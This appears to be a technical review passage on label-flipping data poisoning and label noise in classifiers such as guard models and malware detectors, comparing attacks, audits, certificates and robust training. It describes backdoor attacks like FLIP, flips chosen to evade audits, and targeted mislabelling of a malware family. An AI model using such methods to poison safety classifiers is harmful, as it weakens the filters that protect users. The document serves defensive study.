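Influence estimates that get the size of each effect wrong may still rank the effects usefully. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the predicted and actual effects of removing groups of training examples correlated well on a range of real datasets, even when the errors were large. Their theory shows that this correlation need not hold in general. A developer could use such estimates to decide which of several labelling contractors to check first, but not to predict the miss rate after dropping one contractor's labels.

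*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates for groups of examples were fairly accurate for small networks but poor for large, complex ones. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) argues that the reported fragility is hard to test. In a large dataset, one example's effect on one prediction is close to zero, so a comparison with retraining may be too imprecise to show whether an estimate is right.

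Some newer methods train many models on random subsets of the data and measure how a prediction depends on which examples were included. A developer could do the same with label noise by flipping a different random set of labels for each model. This measures the effects of actual retraining, but estimating small effects takes many models.

Another method, MAGIC, traces the effect of each example's weight backwards through the whole training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), it predicts the effect of changing the training data almost perfectly, whereas earlier approximations often matched the results of retraining poorly. But MAGIC has to repeat this trace for every classifier prediction being analyzed, which may be feasible for one serious miss but is impractical for thousands.

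The evidence on how well influence estimates work for language models is still unsettled. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a keyword-search formula, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. Anyone who uses influence estimates on a guard model should therefore check them by retraining the model with a few of the highest-ranked labels changed.

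### The fewest flips that change a prediction

An attacker may want to change only one decision, such as whether a detector flags a particular malicious file. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measure how hard this is to do to linear classifiers by looking for the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target input the attacker's chosen answer. In one dataset of handwritten digits, changing two of more than a thousand labels was enough for an image of a 0 to be classified as a 4.

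They proved that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof translates a known hard problem, vertex cover, into label flips. Vertex cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. The proof turns each point and each link into a training example and sets up the target so that the smallest set of flips corresponds to the smallest set of points. An algorithm that always found the fewest flips quickly would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

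The RobustRange tool instead computes a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, it splits the training data into small parts, uses an integer program to find the exact minimum number of flips for each part, and adds up the results. The classifier that is best for the whole dataset is also a candidate in every part, so each part's minimum can't exceed the number of flips that classifier needs there. The sum therefore can't exceed the true minimum for the whole dataset.

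To find an upper bound on the number of label flips needed, RobustRange adds many copies of the target with the attacker's chosen label to the training data and trains an ordinary linear classifier. If the classifier gives the target that label, the number of training examples it misclassifies is an upper bound, because flipping those labels would make the classifier fit the data perfectly.

According to the study's introduction, average robustness can be as low as 3% of the training labels. The detailed results are upper bounds, ranging from about 1% for handwritten digits to about 31% for a loan dataset. The lower bounds are much weaker, averaging less than one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets. For a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, the average lower bound was 87 flips and the average upper bound was 2,542, so the true average remains very uncertain.

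The definition can also overstate robustness when the classes overlap, because it requires a classifier that fits every label. Take 1,000 inputs from the running example and a target at x = 0.1, just on the harmful side. A boundary moved past this target still disagrees with about 160 training labels, so the measured robustness is about 160. But this boundary makes only about one more error than the best one, so an algorithm that minimises disagreements could switch to it after one or two flips.

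Flipping all the labels in the upper bound doesn't guarantee success, because another classifier may fit the changed labels equally well and still get the target right. When the researchers flipped these labels and retrained, the new model gave the target the chosen answer 17% of the time on the digits dataset and almost always on several text datasets.

The comparison with an earlier method points to the same weakness. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) developed IP-RELABEL, which uses influence functions to choose which labels to flip and so requires access to the classifier and its loss function. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues ran it on the same 15 datasets. It found an answer for every target on only two datasets, whereas RobustRange did so on all 15. When they counted each failure as flipping the whole training set, RobustRange flipped fewer labels on average on eight datasets.

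That scoring rule strongly affects the comparison. If we count only the targets for which IP-RELABEL found a solution, it has the lower average on ten datasets, though those targets may have been easier. On one set of film reviews, it found a solution for every target and averaged 67 flips, against RobustRange's 1,758. RobustRange's flips produced the chosen answer 99% of the time, against 61% for IP-RELABEL's, but they changed a quarter of the dataset. A developer who wants a realistic estimate of how many labels an attacker must flip should run both methods and take the smaller number that works after retraining.

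### Certificates from voting

A robustness certificate proves that a prediction can't change if someone flips at most a stated number of training labels, so it gives firmer assurance than a failed attack. Such proofs usually require a classifier built for the purpose.

One design, by Levine and Feizi, splits the training data into separate parts without using the labels, trains one classifier on each part, and combines their predictions by vote. Flipping a label affects only the part that contains it, so it can change at most one vote.

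Suppose that 25 classifiers judge a message and 17 call it harmful while eight call it harmless. If four votes change sides, the result is 13 to 12 and the message is still harmful. A fifth change would reverse the result, so the certificate covers four flips. In general, with two classes and an odd number of classifiers, it covers

(votes for the winner − votes for the loser − 1) / 2

flips. Even a unanimous vote of 25 certifies only 12 flips. More parts allow larger certificates but leave each classifier with less data. With 10,000 examples, 25 parts have 400 examples each and 250 parts have only 40.

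The calculation assumes the worst case, in which one flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with the actual number of flips needed to change each classifier's vote. In the example, an attacker has to change five of the 17 "harmful" votes. If the five most fragile classifiers need 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 flips, the attack takes 19 flips, so the certificate covers 18 flips instead of four.

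Those numbers rely on the fact that an extremely wide neural network behaves like a simpler method that compares each input with the training examples. With strong enough regularisation, its score for an input is the sum, over all training examples, of each example's label (+1 or −1) times its similarity to the input. Suppose the terms are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, which total 1.4. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term. Flipping the label for the largest term lowers the total to 0.4, and flipping the next makes it −0.4, so the answer changes after two flips. Starting with the largest terms always changes the answer in the fewest flips here, so the search, which is NP-complete for linear classifiers in general, becomes easy.

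On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this method certified a median of 219 flips with ten parts, against 173 with 1,000 parts. The headline result of up to 26.5% more certified flips in the median with 100 times fewer parts comes from this comparison. The median covers only photographs that the classifier got right. The advantage of using fewer parts depended on strong regularisation, and with weak regularisation using more parts helped.

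The proof is exact only for infinitely wide networks, which real networks only approximate. The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, and the networks worked on features that another model had extracted without labels. This setup is very different from a guard model that learns its own features from labelled text.

### Certificates from random label flips

Rosenfeld and colleagues use noise itself as the defence. Imagine training a classifier many times, each time flipping every label with probability q, and taking the majority answer. An attacker's flips then get mixed up with the random ones and have less effect. If a share p of the training runs gives the majority answer, no set of r flips can change that answer as long as

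r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) × ln(q/(1 − q))]

With q = 0.1 and 99% agreement, the right-hand side is 0.9, so this formula certifies no flips. With q = 0.3 and the same agreement, it certifies four. But more noise usually reduces agreement, so the developer has to balance the two. A more exact calculation certifies about twice as many flips as the formula.

Training thousands of classifiers for each prediction would be impractical. Fitting a linear classifier by least squares on fixed features avoids this. Each prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels, from which one can calculate a guaranteed limit on how often random label flips would change that prediction.

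On the photographs of dogs and fish, this classifier's predictions were correct and certified against 23 flips for 81.3% of the test images. An undefended classifier would have been correct on less than 1% under attacks of that size. On CIFAR-10, predictions for at least half of the test images were correct and certified up to 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. The protection reduced accuracy somewhat, for example from 99.1% to 94.5% at telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The researchers also tested film reviews, which are closer to a content filter's inputs, but with their simple text features the classifier was only about 79% accurate even without an attack.

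Other attackers can alter the examples as well as their labels. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each classifier on a random sample of the data and can add noise to both inputs and labels. They use an f-divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to bound how much an attacker can change the distribution of these randomised training sets, and therefore the classifiers' majority answer. The same calculation works for many combinations of noise and attack, whereas earlier work needed a new proof for each one.

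Adding label noise to random sampling improved the results only in tasks with two classes. For distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, the certificates covered attacks on up to 3.5% of the training data. These results required training 10,000 models for handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and they come from image data only. Because the method estimates vote shares from a finite number of models, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

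### What a certificate guarantees

A certified prediction is stable but may be wrong. A filter that flags everything has a perfect certificate for every input, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified.

Certificates also apply to labels that have already been corrupted. If a prediction has a certificate for 100 flips and an attacker has flipped no more than 100 labels, training on the original labels would have given the same prediction. But if the developer wants the prediction that fully correct labels would give, accidental errors also count towards the 100. If 5% of 10,000 labels are wrong by accident, that is 500 flips, more than most of these certificates cover. Certificates are therefore more useful against a small number of deliberate changes than against careless labelling.

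Gao and colleagues show that learning with certificates is possible whenever ordinary learning is, provided the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the dataset. If the budget is a fixed share of the dataset, they show that such learning is impossible in general, and that for some problems an attacker who knows the target can make almost every prediction wrong.

With voting, more data can protect against a larger number of wrong labels even as the certified percentage shrinks. With 10,000 examples split into 100 parts of 100, a unanimous vote certifies 49 flips, or 0.49% of the labels. With a million examples split into 1,000 parts of 1,000, it certifies 499 flips, but that is only about 0.05%.

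### Choosing a measurement

| Practical question | Measurement | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many labels are wrong now? | Relabelling a random sample from each class | Independent reviewers |
| What would careless labelling do to the error rates? | Noise sweeps that imitate the likely errors | Dozens of training runs and a trusted set |
| Does one group depend on a few labels? | A sweep within that group | A way to identify the group |
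| Which labels contributed most to this miss? | Influence estimates, confirmed by retraining | Access to the model and its training data |
| Could someone change this decision cheaply? | A search for the fewest flips, confirmed by retraining | Usually a linear classifier |
| Can we rule out a change from a few flips? | A robustness certificate | A classifier built for certification |

For a large guard model, the last three methods are most practical if the developer freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on its internal features. Koh and Liang did this in their experiments on images of dogs and fish, as did Rosenfeld and colleagues. The results then describe only the final layer. If the network learned its features from the same labels, flipping a label would also change the features, and a certificate for the final layer would not cover that effect. The developer can avoid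 this problem by using features from a model that never saw those labels, though this would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

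## Can wrong labels be found, and does removing them repair the classifier?

Automated checks can find many wrong labels, especially when most similar examples are labeled correctly. Removing the wrong labels sometimes repairs the classifier completely. Removal works less well when the classes overlap, when the wrong labels cluster together, or when an attacker knows which check the developer will run. Every check also flags some correct labels, often on unusual examples that are necessary for training. The check that finds wrong labels best doesn't always produce the safest classifier, so a developer has to retrain and test the classifier before trusting the repair.

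### Comparing each label with its neighbours

The simplest check assumes that similar inputs usually belong to the same class. Paudice and colleagues built a repair method on this idea. For each training example, it does the following:

1. Find the k most similar training examples.
2. Calculate what share of them have the most common label.
3. If that share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label.

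One test of relabelling used linear classifiers trained on 100 examples from each of three datasets, including a spam collection. When an attacker flipped 20% of the labels, the error on spam rose 4.5-fold. With relabelling, the error was close to that on clean data. Relabelling made the classifiers slightly worse when no labels had been flipped.

Paudice and colleagues chose k using 100 trusted examples, as many as they had for training. A developer in that position could have trained on the trusted examples instead. The method is more useful when the trusted set is much smaller than the training set.

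Whether the repair works also depends on how the wrong labels are spread. If a random 20% of the labels in a region are wrong, a vote among nine neighbours cuts the share of wrong labels to about 2%. If 60% of the labels in one malware family are wrong, the same vote raises the share to about 73%, which helps the attacker. Jagielski and colleagues found that several other filtering methods also had limited success against attacks on a single group.

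Voting doesn't undo one-sided noise either. When 20% of the harmful labels in the running example are flipped, the most common label changes at x = 0.26 instead of x = 0, so a vote among many neighbours relabels everything left of 0.26 "harmless" and everything right of it "harmful". The boundary stays in the wrong place, and the developer can no longer correct it by changing the threshold, because relabelling has erased the proportions of the two labels at each x.

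### Confident learning

Another common method compares each label with a classifier's prediction. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe three steps:

1. Use cross-validation to get a prediction for every example from a model that didn't train on it. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples with its label. This average is the class's threshold. An example labelled "harmless" is a suspected error if its probability of being harmful reaches the threshold for "harmful", and vice versa.
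2. Remove the suspected errors.
3. Retrain, giving more weight to classes that lost many of their examples to wrong labels.

Separate thresholds help when a classifier is overconfident about one class, because that class's threshold rises too. The method assumes class-conditional noise and provably finds the errors exactly under certain conditions, which overlapping classes can break. The table shows what would happen in the running example with 500 inputs per class, 20% of harmful labels flipped and perfectly estimated probabilities.

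| True class and label | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, labelled "harmless" (wrong) | 100 | 65 |
| Harmless, labelled "harmless" (correct) | 500 | 26 |
| Harmful, labelled "harmful" (correct) | 400 | 33 |

Nearly half of the 124 flagged labels are correct. Even if every label were correct, the method would flag about 5% of them.

All the flagged examples lie below x = −0.38 or above x = 0.62. Removing them doesn't move a flexible classifier's boundary, which depends on the labels near x = 0.26. The reweighting in the third step moves the boundary about halfway back, to x = 0.13. Removal probably helps logistic regression more, because wrong labels far from the boundary influence it most.

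People may also disagree with what the method flags. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors it flagged in CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, did not match those people recognised. Developers should have people review the flagged examples, if they can afford it, instead of deleting them automatically.

### An audit of labels changed by FLIP

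*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, a study from October 2026, tested label checks against FLIP, the backdoor attack that changes only labels. The attack changed 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, mostly by relabelling images from one class as another. When trucks were relabelled as deer, the trained network classified 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as deer. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points.

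Besides neighbour tests and confident learning, the researchers used prototypes. A class's prototype is the average of all examples with its label. An example is suspicious if it resembles another class's prototype more than its own class's. Wrong labels distort the prototypes, so the researchers recalculated each one after dropping the 20% of examples furthest from it.

All of these checks measure similarity between images, usually by comparing their features, the lists of numbers a neural network computes for them. If the network was trained on the suspect labels, however, its features for a dog labelled "cat" will be similar to those for cats. The researchers therefore ran the same neighbour test on features from different networks. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, which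 would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Source of the features | AUROC, dogs relabelled as cats |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public network trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Network of the first design, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row shows that the first network did badly because of the labels it had learned, not because of its design. That row isn't a practical defence, though, since a developer with correct labels wouldn't need to audit them.

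The researchers then ran the prototype check on DINOv2 features, deleted the examples it ranked as most suspicious, and retrained the network. The table shows the share of triggered images that the network put in the attacker's class. The last column gives the number of images that could be given the wrong label and still match the labels of at least half of their neighbours.

| Attack | No audit | After the audit | Images that could pass unnoticed |
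|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Car to truck | 99.4% | 24.6% | 72 |
| Cat to dog | 94.4% | 24.4% | 82 |
| Dog to cat | 94.7% | 24.3% | 265 |

About a quarter of the attack's effect remained on three of the four pairs. This slightly overstates the remaining effect for dogs and cats, because a network trained on correct labels also classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats.

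The last column separates the attack that the audit removed from those it only reduced. The researchers calculated the counts in it from the correct labels before running any attacks. But they tested only one pair with a count of zero, and the other counts didn't predict how much of the attack would remain.

The audit's prototype check also deleted far less data than SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's developers recommend, which uses features from the poisoned network. SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images, and the attack still succeeded 1.0% of the time for trucks and 51.3% for dogs. The prototype check deleted fewer than 3,000 images in each case. To find 90% of the wrong labels on trucks, the prototype check would have to delete 69 correctly labelled images, while SPECTRE would have to delete 8,555. For dogs, the prototype check would have to delete 2,082. Computing the DINOv2 features took about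 8% as long as training the network once.

These results come from one dataset, one network design and one trigger. DINOv2 was also well suited to the task, since a nearest-neighbour classifier using its features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The same approach could work for a guard model if the developer used text features from a model that wasn't trained on those labels, but features that don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones would be much less useful.

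### When better detection gives a worse classifier

A high detection score did not reliably lead to a safer network. In the table, each check deleted the same number of images from the dataset in which dogs were mislabeled as cats.

| Check | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 56.9% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
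| Prototypes | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The prototype check has the lowest AUROC but gives by far the safest network. AUROC measures the ranking of all 50,000 labels, but a developer deletes only the few thousand at the top. The area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, is highest for the prototype check. The difference between the two neighbour checks is small enough that it could be due to chance.

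An attacker who knows about the audit can choose flips that look normal. When the attacker chose flips to evade the prototype check, that check found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour test found 58.5%. The neighbour test is also harder to evade. At the same level of caution, the attacker could place only five flips that it would miss, compared with 579 for the prototype check.

However, finding more of these flips made little difference. In a test where each check deleted 5% of the data, the neighbour test found 45% of the flips meant to evade the prototype check, and the prototype check found 28%. After retraining, the attack succeeded 22% of the time with the neighbour test and 24% with the prototype check, too close to tell apart. Choosing flips that would evade the check had already removed most of the backdoor's strength, since it would have worked less than 30% of the time without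 any audit. A more capable attacker might keep more of that strength, because this one adapted only its choice of which labels to flip.

### Deleting rare but correct examples

Label checks flag examples that look out of place in the data, which often include correctly labelled examples from small groups. Suppose a malware family has only five files in the training data, and the files most similar to them outside the family are all harmless. If Paudice and colleagues' method compares each file with its ten nearest neighbours, at most four can come from the same family, so at least six are harmless. With η at 0.5, the method relabels all five files "harmless", and the detector learns to classify the family as harmless.

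EMBER2024 has thousands of families this small. Many probably resemble other malware, whose labels would protect them, but the rest are at risk. Deleting the files does less harm than relabelling them, but it still biases the sample, and the detector must then extrapolate from other files to classify the family.

Overall accuracy would hardly change in either case, so a developer should count how many examples a check removes from each class and each known group, and have people review any group that loses an unusual share. Reviewers can also restore correctly labeled examples. In the running example, they would review 124 flagged inputs instead of all 1,000.

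### Correcting for known flip rates

A developer can also leave the labels alone and change how the classifier learns from them. Loss correction uses a noise matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true class. If 20% of harmful labels are flipped, the matrix is:

| True class | Labelled "harmful" | Labelled "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 1 |

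Suppose the classifier estimates that an input is harmful with probability p. During training, the developer multiplies p by 0.8 to get the probability that the input is labelled "harmful", and penalises the classifier according to how poorly that number fits the actual label. After training, the classifier uses p directly.

This can help even a simple classifier. Logistic regression alone puts the boundary near x = 0.52, as described earlier. Adding this lets the fitted curve level off at 80%, and the boundary returns to 0 given enough data.

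The correction works only if the flip rates are accurate and the same for every example in a class. Suppose one malware family makes up a fifth of the harmful examples, and an attacker flips all of its labels and no others. The flip rate for harmful examples is still 20%, but the corrected classifier passes the whole family because all of its examples are labeled harmless. For other inputs, whose labels are correct, the classifier flags at a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5. In the running example, that would raise the false alarm rate from 15.9% to 21.3%.

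Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, tested Biggio and colleagues' corrected SVM, which assumes uniform noise. On artificial data where the flipped labels were far from the boundary, it was less accurate than an ordinary SVM at four of the five noise levels. With 25% of the labels flipped, its accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 71.7% for the ordinary SVM.

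### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Noise-robust losses limit how much any one label can influence the classifier, and the developer doesn't need to know the flip rates to use them. One example is the absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gives the recorded label. If that probability is only 2%, the absolute error is 0.98, and it cannot exceed 1. The logistic penalty for the same label is 3.9, and it keeps growing as the probability falls.

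The absolute error, one of the losses described earlier that tolerate uniform noise, also weakens attacks that rely on a few extreme examples. It can't help if most labels in a group are wrong. Because it doesn't distinguish wrong labels from correct labels on unusual examples, the classifier may also ignore rare kinds of harm.

Adversarial training prepares the classifier for label flips chosen by an attacker. FLORAL, a method proposed by Bal and colleagues, trains an SVM in rounds. In each round, it finds the examples that most influence the boundary, flips the labels of a random half of them, and adjusts the SVM to fit the changed data. The aim is to keep the boundary from depending heavily on a small number of labels.

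The table shows accuracy on film reviews after an attacker flipped influential labels. RoBERTa is a language model, and the other methods train an SVM on features from a fine-tuned RoBERTa model.

| Labels flipped | RoBERTa | Ordinary SVM | SVM after neighbour relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
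| 40% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 86.4% |

FLORAL beat RoBERTa by nine points when 40% of the labels were wrong, but an ordinary SVM trained on the same kind of features achieved almost all of that gain. FLORAL's advantage over the ordinary SVM was larger on the artificial data, where it scored 76.8% against 71.7% at the highest noise level. Neighbour relabelling, which had worked well for Paudice and colleagues, did more harm than good on the film reviews.

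FLORAL assumes that attackers target the labels that most influence the boundary. Bal and colleagues found that it also worked against several other published attacks, but they caution that its effectiveness may vary. They measured overall accuracy, so their tests don't show whether FLORAL protects a small group.

### Reweighting and trusted examples

Reweighting a biased sample can't replace missing kinds of input. According to Tepeli and Gonçalves, it can also be less effective when examples have many features or the training set is small. Their alternative is self-training, in which the classifier labels new examples itself. For each class, the algorithm takes the examples with the highest-confidence predictions, groups them by similarity and adds one from each group to the training set. It then retrains the classifier, for up to 100 rounds in total.

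Self-training assumes that the classifier's confident predictions are mostly right. If an attacker has mislabelled most of a malware family, the classifier may confidently give new members of the family the same wrong label, and each round would then add more errors.

Another approach learns the weights from a small trusted set. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested one such method, MW-Net, after flipping 20% of CIFAR-10 labels at random. MW-Net raised accuracy from 70.0% to 91.2% when the trusted set was 100 correctly labelled images, and still raised it to 81.8% when 20 of the 100 were mislabelled.

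Some defences are far more fragile. One detector of images with hidden triggers found 99.95% of them when its trusted images were all clean, but only 3.1% when one of the 100 trusted images was poisoned. Zeng and colleagues also found that people spotted changed labels much better than existing automated methods did, but still missed some.

### Keeping wrong labels out

Some wrong labels are easier to prevent than to find later. In independent double labelling, two people label each example without seeing each other's answer, and a third settles disagreements. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the first two disagree on 18% of examples and the final error rate is 2.8%. If examples are also assigned at random, an attacker who controls 5% of the annotators would supply both initial labels for only about 0.25% of examples. The benefit disappears if annotators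 make the same mistakes, or if attackers can choose what to label.

A limit on each contributor's share should apply within each group as well as to the whole dataset. In a dataset of 100,000 files, a 0.1% limit lets one contributor label 100 files, enough to mislabel most of a 150-file malware family. Limits also fail when one person controls many accounts, as in the spam campaigns that used compromised email accounts.

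Signed records protect labels after annotators submit them. Each record shows who changed a label, when, and what it was before, and has a digital signature that reveals later tampering. If a contributor is found to be malicious, the developer can find and reverse all their changes. But a valid signature doesn't show that a label is correct, so a careless annotator or someone with a stolen signing key can still submit wrong labels.

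Random re-audits, in which new reviewers relabel a sample, can catch errors that got past the other safeguards. Checking 300 random labels gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 1% are wrong. Small attacks are much harder to find. In the experiment on comments about Buddhism, 209 of 269,037 labels were wrong, so the same check would have had only a 21% chance of finding one. Checking ten labels on comments about Buddhism would almost certainly have revealed the problem, but the developer would need to know to check that group.

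None of these safeguards can catch a mistaken labelling guideline. Annotators who follow a guideline to mark every question about viruses as harmful will agree with one another, stay within their limits, sign their work and pass the re-audit. Finding this kind of error requires checking the guideline itself, for example by asking outside experts to judge a sample of inputs without it.

### What EU law requires

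The EU's AI Act sets rules for training data in systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires data management to cover labelling, cleaning, and checks for harmful biases and gaps. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, confirms that this includes the labels. The article sets no maximum error rate. Developers who remove wrong labels must also keep the data representative, and deleting too many rare examples could make it less so.

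The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved a rule from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Under this rule, developers may exceptionally use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect and correct bias if they meet strict safeguards and other data would not work.

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the technical measures must suit the circumstances and risks, and must address data poisoning where appropriate. The article doesn't prescribe a particular method, such as double labelling or a robustness certificate.

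Neither article applies yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Spam filters and chatbot guard models are not on these lists as such, so many of the classifiers discussed here may fall outside both articles. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.
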